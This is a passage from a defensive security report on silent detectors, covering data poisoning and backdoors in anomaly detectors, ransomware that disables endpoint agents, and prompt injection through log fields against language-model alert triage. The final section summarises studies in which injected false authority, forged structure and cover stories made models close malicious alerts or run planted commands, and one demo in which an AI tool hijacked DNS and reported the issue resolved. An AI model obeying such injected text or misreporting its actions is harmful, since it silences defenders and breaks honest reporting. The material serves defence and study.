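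Keeping more than four patterns did not protect the detector. The group's remedy, also called ANTIDOTE, replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their own median. A few extreme values barely change it. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the variance jumps to about 1,311, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold by a more robust method. According to Huang and colleagues, ANTIDOTE greatly reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisoned data. Such robust statistics assume that most of the data are genuine, so an intruder who can influence most of the measurements may still get through.

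Another defence is to keep all old training data. Huang and colleagues report that, for one simple type of detector, the number of data points an attacker needs then grows exponentially with how far the attacker wants to move the model. But keeping old data also makes the model slower to follow legitimate changes, and they considered secure retraining an open problem.

### Poisoning through one false sensor

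Kravchik and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do the same to a neural network that monitors a physical process. Their attacker knew the model and its retraining schedule exactly, but controlled only one tank-level sensor, and the PLC received the same false values as the detector. The attacker in Erba and colleagues' experiments was less constrained and could alter the detector's data separately.

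The detector was an autoencoder that modelled three or four related signals from SWaT, the Singapore treatment plant. Its owner retrained it only on readings that had raised no alert. The attacker moved the false level step by step towards the value needed for the final attack. The poisoning counted as successful if the detector then missed that attack and raised no false alarms during normal operation.

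The researchers tried seven attacks that would overfill or drain a tank, each against four versions of the detector, which examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. A simple method of choosing the steps succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, and a more mathematical one in 20. Longer sequences made poisoning harder. For one attack, the simple method needed one poisoned stretch of data against the 2-reading version and 15 against the 30-reading version.

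Lowering the alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. At the default setting, two attacks that changed the level gradually needed only one or two poisoned stretches. Halving the threshold caused many attempts to fail, and it could go down to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms on SWaT data. In a small test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 poisoned stretches to defeat a short-sequence detector paired with a long-sequence one, compared with eight and five to defeat each alone.

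This may not work so well in a real plant. The researchers used recorded data, and the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the detector's whole original training set. Operators would have time to notice, and ordinary changes in the process could undo the poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the researchers, emphasised how robust such detectors are.

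Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, then used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings. They found it hard even to design a stealthy attack. The controllers compensated for small and medium changes, and large ones quickly triggered a safety shutdown. The same attack could also end differently if it began slightly later.

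The PLC acts on the false readings, so the poisoning itself disturbs the real process. This is useful to a responder, because someone who checks the level with a dipstick might find that the display is wrong before the main attack begins.

The 2022 study also tested whether poison designed for an autoencoder would hide the attack from a convolutional network. The poison failed in all 70 configurations, which used artificial signals. The forged readings of Erba and colleagues, however, deceived every type of model they tried. A second detector of a different design may therefore be more useful against poisoning than against forged readings. The poison still affected the convolutional network, whose error on the attack fell by about as much as the autoencoder's but stayed high enough to raise the alarm.

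Attack data can also get into a training set by accident, for example when someone mislabels the period of an old incident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT data and added contamination equal to 1% to 10% of the clean set. Inserted attack records did the most damage, especially to detectors that score a reading by its distance from its neighbours. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

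PCA was among the steadier methods in that study, although it did badly on the backbone network. The results probably differ because Ozbek and colleagues did not tailor the contamination to any model, whereas the Berkeley group chose traffic that would mislead PCA. Ozbek and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds with uncontaminated data, which a plant with a compromised archive may not have.

### Backdoors that leave ordinary performance intact

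A detector with a backdoor has learned to label attacks harmless when they carry a particular pattern, but it classifies other attacks correctly. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network trained on a public collection of network flows. Poisoning one training record in 100,000 was enough to create a backdoor. Attacks with the pattern usually went undetected, while the model's results on ordinary test data hardly changed. Patterns in packet timing needed the smallest share of poisoned records.

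To plant this kind of backdoor, an attacker needs some influence over labelled training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) suggests that an attacker might, for example, upload a poisoned dataset to a public hosting site or bribe staff at a labelling company. It also notes that researchers consider intrusion detectors hard to backdoor. Ariffin et al. (2026) examine another route in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Their detector stores old examples and trains on them again at each update, so poisoned examples in the store keep reinforcing the backdoor.

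To find a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a set of attack records and measured how large a change made the model classify most of them as harmless. This test was not enough to find the backdoor, because small changes to some features can also fool a healthy model. In one poisoned model, the feature that carried the backdoor ranked only 21st.

They then trained a reference model of the same design on a small set of trusted data. They ran the search on both models and ranked the features by how much the results differed. The poisoned feature came first in one test and second in another, narrowly behind a related feature. The comparison gives an analyst a short list of features to investigate, if the organisation has data it can trust.

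### Signs that a model has been moved

A responder first needs to know how the owner retrains the detector. BAE Systems' study lists questions to ask, including how often retraining happens, how much new data it needs, and whether it updates the old model or replaces it. With the answers and the saved versions of the detector, the responder can look for three signs.

One sign of poisoning is an alarm threshold that creeps upwards. Many owners recalculate the threshold at each retraining from the model's errors on the training data, so unusual records in that data push it up. Suppose the detector is retrained weekly and the threshold rises by 3% each time. After 12 weeks it is 43% higher, since 1.03¹² is about 1.43. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, guidance from a software project, suggests an alert when key features of the baseline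 shift by more than 20%. A team that applied this limit to the threshold would never get an alert if it compared each version only with the one before, but would get one at the seventh retraining if it compared each version with the original. Neither comparison would reveal the poisoning if the threshold were fixed, as in Kravchik and colleagues' tests, where the poison instead lowered the model's error on the attack.

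Another sign is a fall in alerts without any change in the plant or network. If a detector that has averaged 20 alerts a week raises only eight in one week, a count that low would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time if alerts arrive independently. Real alerts often come in clusters, so the evidence is weaker than that. Someone may also have tuned the detector or disconnected a data feed, which the change log should show. A steady alert rate is little reassurance, since targeted poisoning leaves most of the detector's behaviour unchanged.

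The most informative sign is disagreement between the live model and a frozen reference model, an older copy the owner keeps where the detector's administrators cannot change it. The responder runs both models on the same recorded data, each with its own threshold, and lists what only the older one flags. Legitimate changes, such as a new pump, also cause disagreement, but an engineer can often explain them. Unexplained disagreements that concern one sensor or one route are worth checking directly.

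This comparison can miss an attack. Both models will accept well-forged readings, and a copy made after the poisoning began may share the fault. The two models may also agree on all recorded traffic if nobody has yet used the pattern that triggers a backdoor. To find such a backdoor, the responder has to alter the inputs, as Spelter and colleagues did.

Drift-monitoring software is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *Online AutoML* (2026) found that the alarms of one common drift monitor never coincided with poisoned records when the attacker had flipped labels, and seldom did when the attacker had added noise. In one noise test, the monitor reported 24 drifts, and only one fell on a poisoned record.

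### Seeded tests

A seeded test sends a harmless, known attack sample through the live detector to see whether it still raises an alert. The steps are:

1. Choose samples of different attacks that the detector caught when its owner had good reason to trust it, and note what share of such samples it caught then.
2. Agree the time with the SOC lead and, in a plant, with the people responsible for safety. Use recorded or simulated data that go only to the detector, so that no controller can act on them.
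3. Feed each sample in as close to the original data source as is safe, so that the test covers the collection software as well as the model.
4. Wait for the normal alert delay, then check the analyst's screen. An alert in the detector's own log may never have left the machine.
5. Record the result outside the network under suspicion, and repeat with the next sample.

If a healthy detector catches 90% of such samples, the chance that it misses three independent ones in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Suppose the team thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the detector had stopped working entirely. Bayes' rule then gives:

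| Misses in a row | Chance of this from a healthy detector | Chance that the detector has stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.1% |

The samples must be independent. If all three are variants of one attack, a healthy detector that misses one may miss them all, so the chance of three misses is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. A broken data feed could also cause three misses. Abstractions Lab advises retraining a detector that fails to catch injected samples. Retraining during a suspected attack could make things worse, because the new training data may also be poisoned.

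Partial damage takes more samples to find. If poisoning has cut recall from 90% to 70%, the detector will still catch three samples in a row about a third of the time. With 20 samples, a healthy detector would catch 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence of a problem.

A pass is harder to interpret. A healthy detector with 90% recall catches three attack samples in a row 73% of the time (0.9³). One whose recall has fallen to 45% does so 9% of the time, so three alerts would lower a 10% probability of such general damage to about 1.4%. But a detector with a targeted backdoor catches ordinary attack samples as often as a healthy one. Three alerts would therefore leave a 10% probability of a backdoor unchanged, as would more tests of the same kind.

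The samples would have to include the attacker's pattern, which the tester doesn't know. In a plant, the tester has a better chance of including it, because an attacker can do serious damage in only a limited number of ways. Kravchik and colleagues' attacker, for example, taught the detector to accept a false level in a particular tank. A tester who simulated dangerous false levels in every tank would have a fair chance of including that one, but would still miss an attack that differed enough from the samples.

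### Rolling back, and finding the first poisoned batch

Rollback means replacing the live model with an earlier version. Abstractions Lab recommends keeping old versions with integrity checks for this purpose. Before rolling back, the team should copy the live model, its settings and its training data as evidence. It should also stop automatic retraining, or the next update may poison the model again. For a detector like the one Ariffin et al. describe, the team has to restore the stored examples too.

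The older model may be badly out of date. On a testbed that has drifted as far as the one Kravchik and colleagues mention, it would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Analysts can run it beside the current model and check by hand where the two disagree, so that they don't rely on either alone.

Choosing the version is harder. Abstractions Lab gives no method for it, and the obvious one, going back to the last version that detects the attack, can be wrong. Suppose a team has a recording of the attack and runs it through six weekly versions of an autoencoder with an alarm threshold of 0.25:

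| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the recorded attack | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Version 5 still raises the alarm, but only just, and would miss a slightly milder attack. The error began to fall with version 2, so the batch added for that version is the first to suspect, and version 1 is the safer choice. Real figures would be noisier. The first poisoned batches are also the hardest to recognise, because the attacker made them small enough to pass as normal.

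If the team has no recording of the attack, it can retrain the detector with and without each archived batch and compare the results on known cases. Huang and colleagues describe a spam filter that tested individual training messages this way and rejected every message from one type of poisoning attack. That attack obviously damaged the filter's accuracy, but a small step in a slow campaign, or a backdoor whose pattern is missing from the known cases, might make no measurable difference.

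Evidence from outside the detector can set a cutoff date for trusted training data. If login records date the intruder's first entry to 3 March, a model trained only on data from before then is a reasonable choice, unless the intruder was there earlier or has altered the records. When the date is uncertain, an earlier version produces more false alarms, but a later one may still be poisoned.

If the original training set was poisoned, no saved version of the detector is clean. The team has to train a new model on data it trusts or repair the old one. Spelter and colleagues propose removing the suspect records and retraining, or disabling the parts of the network that respond to the backdoor's pattern and then retraining briefly on clean data. Both repairs depend on the team having identified the pattern correctly.

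## Ransomware attacks in which the endpoint detector is switched off or starved of data

Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, can stop a computer's endpoint detector (EDR) or cut off its data once they have administrator rights. They therefore rarely need to poison the detector, which takes patience and some knowledge of how its owner retrains it.

ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) examines how the Gentlemen, a ransomware group, equips its attackers to disable detectors. The group's operators write the ransomware and rent it to affiliates, who break into networks and keep 90% of any ransom. Most groups leave affiliates to find their own disabling tools, but the Gentlemen's operators maintain a collection and supply it to them. ESET suspected this in February 2026, and internal data leaked from the group in May confirmed it. The group's main tool targets more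 than 400 processes, which ESET matched to 48 products with the help of AI. The targets include Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, and the agents of log-collection products such as Wazuh. A second security agent on the same computer is therefore a poor independent check, because the same intruder can stop both.

It is harder to say how common such attacks are. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Halcyon counted 1,988 publicly claimed attacks by 89 groups in the second quarter of 2026. Halcyon found that disabling endpoint detectors had become standard practice among the leading groups, but its count does not show how many victims had their detector disabled. ESET and Halcyon both sell protection against ransomware, so they have a commercial interest in the threat looking serious. Vendors also disagree about whether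 ransomware attacks are increasing. Halcyon's total was 5.7% lower than in the previous quarter, while GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* reports 2,279 victims, a rise of 7%.

Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior*, also a vendor report, covers 15 intrusions by the Gentlemen group and comes closer to giving a rate. Two versions of the group's main disabling tool each appeared in six intrusions. Some attackers tried several tools, so these sets may overlap, and the published counts show only that at least six of the 15 intrusions (40%) involved an attempt to disable the detector. Such attempts can fail. Sophos' software detected one of the tools, and an endpoint detector worked during the 2025 attack on a Polish heat plant.

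Still, the 40% figure is a reason not to assume that m, the chance that an attacker has muted the detector, is small. If m were 0.4 and an intact detector had 90% recall, the absence of alerts would lower the estimated probability of an attack only from 20% to 10.4%.

### An intrusion on 4 August 2026

*Akira Hits Safe Mode*, by the security company Huntress, gives unusually exact times for an attack by an affiliate of Akira, another ransomware group. The detector that stopped working was Huntress' own. The attacker came in through a virtual private network (VPN), a gateway for remote staff, and soon reached the domain controller, the server that checks logins and permissions across a Windows network.

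| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 03:45 | The VPN logs a burst of failed logins under several usernames |
| 03:52:42 | The attacker logs in with a valid account that needs no second factor |
| Nearly two hours later | The attacker opens a session on the domain controller and exports lists of all users and computers |
| Not published | The attacker copies shared files and uploads them to cloud storage |
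| 06:29:21 | The attacker forces a restart, after which neither the Huntress agent nor Microsoft Defender's real-time protection is running |
| 06:34:29 | The ransomware starts, and about two minutes later the machine runs out of memory |
| 07:43:50 | A scheduled Defender scan identifies the ransomware but cannot remove it |
| 08:10:38 | The attacker restarts the machine normally, and protection returns |
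| 08:12:28 | Defender quarantines the ransomware |

The machine had no working protection for 1 hour and 41 minutes, according to *They switched the EDR off with a reboot*, a commentary by another security firm, Everywan. The first detection came almost four hours after the attacker logged in. Nothing was encrypted, apparently because the restart had left the machine short of memory. Huntress treats this as luck and warns that a machine with more memory might have fared worse. The attacker already had the files and could threaten to publish them.

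The agent ran on only a fraction of the computers in the attacker's list, so many had no detector to disable. The VPN log had recorded the failed logins and the successful one more than two and a half hours before the restart. Someone reading that log could have acted while the agent was still running.

Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes a July 2025 intrusion in which partial coverage also helped the attacker. The attacker logged in at 10:56 UTC on 12 July and had taken gigabytes by 21:08. The endpoint detector led responders to the intrusion only on the fourth day, when the attacker returned to the first server and tried to copy more data.

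### Four states of a silent agent

The console is the screen where the SOC sees its agents and their alerts. An empty alert list looks the same whether every agent is healthy or some have stopped working, so the SOC also has to check the state of each agent.

| State | What the console shows | Risk of false assurance | Does a heartbeat catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gone | The machine is missing, offline or eventually "inactive" | High if staff look only at alerts | Usually, if the machine had an agent before |
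| Agent present but sending nothing | The machine is online, but its newest event is old | High, because "online" looks healthy | A basic heartbeat does not |
| Agent sending only part of its data | The machine is online and some events are recent | High, because the missing data are easy to overlook | Only if it reports on each data source |
| Agent running on stale detection content | The machine is online and its events look normal | High for attacks newer than the content | Only if it reports version numbers |

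A missing agent is the easiest problem to spot, but the console may be slow to label the device inactive. According to Microsoft, Defender for Endpoint applies that label after more than seven days without signals. In the Gentlemen intrusions, the median time from first observed activity to ransomware was about two days, so a SOC that waited for the label would often learn of the missing agent after the ransomware had run. Some Akira and DragonForce attacks took less than an hour, according to Poireault.

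An endpoint agent can stay connected while sending no security events. ThreatAware's *Silent failure* describes a laptop that checked in with the device-management system this morning and appears online in the endpoint console, but its latest security data are twelve days old. The cause may be harmless. For instance, a Mac that has slept for a weekend can keep its control connection to Microsoft's service without sending sensor data.

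Microsoft's guidance applies the label "no sensor data" to a device that can report only part of its data. Red Canary's *Troubleshooting Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Sensor Issues* warns that such a device can trigger only limited alerts. An analyst who sees one alert from it may conclude that the detector works, even if the agent has stopped reporting network connections, for example.

An agent with stale content runs and reports normally, but its models or rules are out of date. The Hacker News' *Researcher Drops BigDiskBuster Zero-Day PoC That Blocks Microsoft Defender Updates* (2026) describes a tool, published in September, that is meant to cause this. No independent researcher had confirmed that it worked, and it was unclear whether a blocked update would raise an alert. Attackers used an earlier update-blocking tool by the same author before Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in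 May. Responders can check for stale content by comparing the version numbers on the machine with the vendor's current ones.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that an agent sends to show it is running. MITRE's *Endpoint Health Beacon* warns that the signal may stop because someone switched the computer off, that an intruder may leave it running, and that an intruder who learns its format may imitate it. Cryptographic protection makes imitation harder, but an intruder who controls the computer may also be able to use its keys. A heartbeat can include software versions and settings, which would reveal out-of-date content if the agent reports them truthfully. The server should work out the age and number of events from what it has received, without relying on the agent's reports about them.

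A heartbeat alarm can also come too late. If the agent in the Akira case had sent a heartbeat every minute, with an alarm after five missed heartbeats, the alarm would have come at about 06:34, after the attackers had stolen the files and just as the ransomware started. Setting the alarm to go off after fewer missed heartbeats would give more warning but also cause more alarms from ordinary restarts.

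Even so, checking the agents can help more than improving the model. In the earlier case where m is 0.4, suppose that checks for heartbeats and fresh events detect three in four muted agents and never fail a healthy one. If the agent passes and there is no alert, the chance of an attack falls from 20% to 3.9%. Without the checks, raising the model's recall to 99% would lower the chance of an attack, given no alert, to 9.3%.

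### Signs that need no alert

An agent that sends only part of its data usually sends fewer events than before. Responders have to compare its count with the same machine's counts at the same time of the week, because a busy server may produce more events in an hour than a laptop does in a day. Suppose a server sent 9,800, 10,100, 10,300, 10,400, 10,600, 10,900 and 11,300 events between 10:00 and 11:00 on the last seven Tuesdays. The median is 10,400 and the median absolute deviation is 300. If the server sends 4,100 events in that hour this Tuesday, the count is 21 median absolute deviations below the median, and responders should investigate.

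Counting each type of event separately is better than counting only the total, since a rise in file events can hide the loss of all login events. Counts can also fall because of a public holiday or a change in the server's work. If an intruder reduces the data slowly, the baseline will fall with it, so the SOC needs to keep an old baseline for comparison.

Some systems number their events, and a gap in the numbers suggests that records are missing. If a collector receives event 5,240 and then event 5,391, it lacks 150 events. A network fault or a full buffer may have caused the loss, so the SOC should first check whether the agent can send the events again. An agent that stops leaves no gap until it resumes, and events that an intruder suppresses before they are numbered never leave one.

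Changes to drivers and services also leave traces. MITRE's *Host Status* (2021) lists Windows records of unexpected shutdowns, the event log stopping, changes to Sysmon's configuration and changes in Defender's state. Huntress adds unusual start-up modes and stopped security services. On a server, each of these should match an approved change. Analysts should check a new driver closely even if it appears to come from a security company, because ESET found that some tools for disabling security software carried the names and icons of security vendors and invalid copies of their signatures. They should use a different computer to verify the driver's signature.

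A simple sign is a machine that appears on the network but not in the console. It may be a printer, a new computer awaiting its agent or something an intruder has added. Huntress mentions an earlier Akira case in which the attacker ran the ransomware on a new virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that had no agent. Everywan starts with a simpler check, comparing the number of computers in the company's directory with the number that have an agent.

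### Comparing network and endpoint records

Network flow records list the connections that pass a probe or switch, and many endpoint agents record connections too. If an agent normally records 95% of the connections in its machine's flow records, a sharp fall in that share suggests that the agent is losing data.

Suppose that a SOC compares both sets of records for one hour:

| Machine | Connections in network records | Connections in endpoint records | Share today | Usual share |
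|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 1,840 | 1,795 | 98% | 97% |
| Application server | 2,110 | 0 | 0% | 96% |
| Domain controller | 3,950 | 1,020 | 26% | 95% |
| Laptop | 0 | 0 | None | 97% |
| Machine unknown to the console | 640 | 0 | 0% | None |

The file server's agent is sending connection data as usual. The application server is busy, but its agent is sending no connection records, so the SOC should check whether other kinds of event still arrive. The domain controller's agent has lost most of its connection data. The laptop is probably off, asleep or away from the office. The SOC should find out who owns the remaining machine and, if nobody recognises it, treat it as possibly an intruder's.

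The network records can then show what the agents missed. If the application server normally sends 0.2 gigabytes an hour to outside addresses but has just sent 46 gigabytes to a storage service, it may be uploading stolen files. The attackers in the Akira case and in several Gentlemen intrusions used cloud storage for this. A backup could look similar, so the SOC should check the destination against the company's own storage accounts.

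To match the records, the SOC needs logs that show which machine had which address at the time, because computers change addresses. The clocks must also agree to within a minute or so. A probe at the edge of the network will miss traffic between two machines inside it, and several machines may share one outside address. Encryption does not prevent the comparison, which needs no message contents.

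The comparison also fails when an agent's detection content is out of date, because the agent still records connections normally but may not recognise the attack. A seeded test with a recent sample works better in that case. The network records should not come only from the VPN gateway or firewall, since ransomware groups often break in through these devices. A probe deeper in the network, with its own administrator accounts, provides a more independent check.

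### Laptops asleep and failed updates

When an endpoint agent stops reporting, the cause is almost always harmless. Laptops sleep, updates fail, and reinstalled machines leave their old entries in the console. A SOC that treated every silent agent as an attack would soon have no time for anything else, so it needs a quick way to tell whether the machine is asleep or still running.

Instructions from the software company Thread route each case by comparing the status of the device with that of its agent. If the device is online but its agent is silent, the case goes to the security team. If both are offline, it goes to the team that looks after devices. Three or more episodes in 30 days suggest a broken agent. Anything that staff cannot verify goes to a person.

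Two changes would make the rule safer during a suspected attack. Servers are not supposed to sleep, so an offline server should also be reported to the security team. A history of faults shouldn't be a reason to dismiss a new one, because an intruder may choose a machine whose agent often fails.

Suppose a company has 2,000 computers, and at 10:00 the agents on 240 of them are not reporting. Network records show no traffic from 228 of these machines, of which 225 are laptops and three are servers. The other 12 are active. Red Canary's *Verify a Defender for Endpoint Agent is Collecting Telemetry with KQL* suggests searching by computer name, because a machine may be reporting under a new sensor identifier. This search accounts for seven of the 12. Another three stopped reporting during an overnight update that the vendor confirms is faulty. The SOC now has five machines to investigate instead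 of 240: the remaining two active machines and the three servers with no traffic.

When many agents fail at once, the cause is often a faulty update, but it can also be an attack. In one Gentlemen intrusion, according to Sophos, the attacker used a central server to run a script that was probably meant to stop security software on many machines. Before blaming an update, the SOC should confirm that one went out at that time and that the affected machines received it. For laptops outside the office, which the company's probes cannot monitor, the SOC needs another source of data, such as login records from cloud services.

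### Looking for the attack without the agent

When responders cannot explain why an agent has reported nothing, they have to rely on other records. Network flow records can show uploads, remote sessions and connections to machines that a computer has never contacted, but they rarely show which program or person was responsible.

Responders should check login records for new administrator accounts, unexpected password changes and any single account that suddenly reaches many machines. They should begin with VPN and cloud login records, since an intruder who controls the domain controller can delete its logs. On the third day of the intrusion that Airbus Protect investigated, the attacker created an account with a name that suggested firewall backups and gave it full control of the Windows network. The next day, the attacker tried to log on to more than 50 machines.

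In one of the Gentlemen intrusions that Sophos studied, the attacker deleted three kinds of Windows log on several machines. The DFIR Report's *Flash Alert* describes another, in April 2026, in which the attacker cleared logs and switched off Defender's protections before the ransomware ran, three days into the intrusion. Logs survive if they are copied to write-once storage before the attacker deletes them, because nobody can alter or delete the copies for a set period. The storage needs administrator accounts outside the Windows network. An intruder can still create a gap in the copies by stopping the program that forwards the logs, so the SOC should treat such a gap as a sign of intrusion.

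As a last resort, responders can examine a machine from outside its running system. They copy the disk and read the copy on a clean computer, so they do not depend on software the intruder may have changed. If the machine is virtual, its host can usually save the disk and memory together, provided the intruder does not control the host too. Responders should save the memory before switching the machine off, because The DFIR Report found activity in memory that did not always appear in command logs.

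Such an examination can take hours per machine, so responders should prepare a way to collect the copies that doesn't depend on the endpoint product. Airbus Protect's team had to work almost entirely through an endpoint product while the victim's administrators were unavailable. The product limited the size of downloads, so the team had to split its evidence into parts and fetch them by hand while the attacker was still trying to get back in.

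## Language-model alert triage misled by text in the logs

Even when a detector raises an alert, the SOC may never act on it. Many SOCs now pass their alerts through a language model before a person sees them. If text that an attacker has put in the logs misleads the model, it dismisses the alert along with thousands of others, while the endpoint agents look healthy and the detector works as designed.

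### How the attacker's words reach the model

A SOC may ask a model to label an alert as harmless or malicious, summarise the records behind it, or recommend a response. Some SOCs also let it close alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulated company of 200 people whose systems recorded 422,509 events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, and other software combined the signals into 85 alerts for the model. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed. This removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why such tools appeal to SOCs.

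The events contain text that outsiders wrote. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the user agent, a label the visitor's software supplies to identify itself. Other logs record attempted usernames, the names of websites a computer looked up, or the input that caused an error. An attacker can put a sentence in any of these fields without an account on the system.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to change what the model does. A triage model is vulnerable to it because it receives the SOC's instructions and the log as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that one web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it, and that the defender's logging delivers that text to the model.

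### False authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of injected text against four defences on three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. In each condition they used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious, and put the injected text into one field of each malicious log. The first kind was a plain order to ignore earlier instructions. The second falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security manager. The third forged the structure of the input by imitating the end of the log and a finished verdict. The fourth was made to look encoded.

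The plain orders got malicious logs labelled benign only in a few summaries and recommendations, and the encoded-looking text never did. The table shows how often the other two kinds succeeded.

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Advice: false authority | Advice: forged structure | Average of all 12 conditions |
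|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 11.8% |

The model labelled none of the logs containing plain orders as benign, so it could recognise these attacks. The 68% is therefore due to the false claims rather than ordinary mistakes.

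The 96% is harder to notice in practice. The summaries in that condition left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they never labelled the malicious logs benign. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

The lowest average attack success rate, 11.8%, makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. An attacker who chose the better kind for each task would have succeeded 33%, 38% and 20% of the time against the same defence.

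Pandey and Bhujang tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and their logs contained no real traffic. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a SOC should expect from a current model, and are more useful for choosing which kinds of text to test.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models also resist obvious injections better than they resist injections written to fit the surrounding text. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to simulated incidents. Obvious injections worked in 0% to 7% of incidents, and injections written to fit the context worked in 15% to 25%.

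*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on fixing faults in cloud systems, with commands planted in the logs they read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of the planted commands verbatim in 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Sonnet ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of its trials but in none of 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Telling the models only to investigate and report cut the rate of executing planted commands to zero or near zero for most of them, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials.

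Microsoft's commercial filter for such text detected one of Shah's 32 attack texts when they were in a log, and Google's detected none. Both filters detected the same texts outside a log.

Sonnet 4.6 can still be misled, despite its zero on Shah's 32 texts. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, researchers at the security company Tenet succeeded 90% of the time against the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with text disguised as output from a security scanner.

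Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that attacks using text injected into logs succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three production models without special defences. Layered defences reduced this to 8.4%. Splitting the injected text across several log entries, which gets past filters that examine one entry at a time, worked 76.4% of the time.

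Canale's tests, from November 2026, used the newest models. Fixed texts that resembled instructions did not make Google's Gemini 4 close any alerts, and made a smaller Gemini model close only one. Canale then let an attacker see each verdict and try again. Excluding alerts that the models closed anyway, Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt and no more in the next three, while the smaller model closed 56% within eight attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that maintenance staff had approved a program. Telling a model to treat log fields as data does little against a cover story, because the story is false data and contains no instruction.

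Real attackers seldom see the verdicts, as Apruzzese and colleagues argued about network detectors, so the 56% figure probably overstates the risk. The 17% figure is for a single attempt, but it comes from only 24 alerts.

### Gaslight and the DEF CON 34 demonstrations

The North Korea-linked macOS backdoor mentioned earlier contains 38 fake system messages, according to *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The messages imitate the format that a triage tool might use for its own messages. They report expired credentials, full disks and failed operations, apparently to make the tool stop early or refuse to analyse the file. An earlier sample, described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), relied on a single direct instruction, which failed against some models.

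SentinelLABS does not report that Gaslight fooled any tool. Its design still matters to a SOC because an analysis that stops early produces no verdict. If the SOC's software treats that as "nothing found", the attacker can get past triage without a false verdict. The software should instead leave the alert open and send it to a person.

At DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, several speakers examined tools like those that companies use. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* traced which attacker-written fields survive a real company's log processing and reach the models. Log systems may shorten or rewrite fields, but laboratory tests usually skip this step. Seymour lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations and blocked analysis among the possible effects. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* built a representative triage tool and changed one piece of evidence per trial.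 Changing a single field could change the verdict while the explanation stayed coherent, so a wrongly closed alert looked properly investigated.

In Tenet's GhostJacking demonstration, the security company Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it, including the text in its user agent. An AI tool reviewing blocked requests then read the record, redirected the company's internet address to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a set-up that might allow this. These were demonstrations, and none of this work documents a real intrusion that a SOC missed because a model had closed the alert.

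### When the detector fired and nobody was told

Language-model triage can create false assurance after an attack has been detected, even if no attacker has tried to mislead the model. In Canale's simulation, triage of every alert left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%) with no open alert before anyone added misleading text. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed a four-day attack that produced 1,247 alerts, and every approach it compared missed at least 40.4% of the alerts related to the attack.

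This changes the earlier calculation. The table uses the same 20% chance of an attack and the same intact detector, with a model assumed to remove 90% of false alarms. The last column gives the chance of an attack when no alert has reached a person.

| Detected attacks that the model wrongly closes | Attacks a person hears about | Chance of attack after silence |
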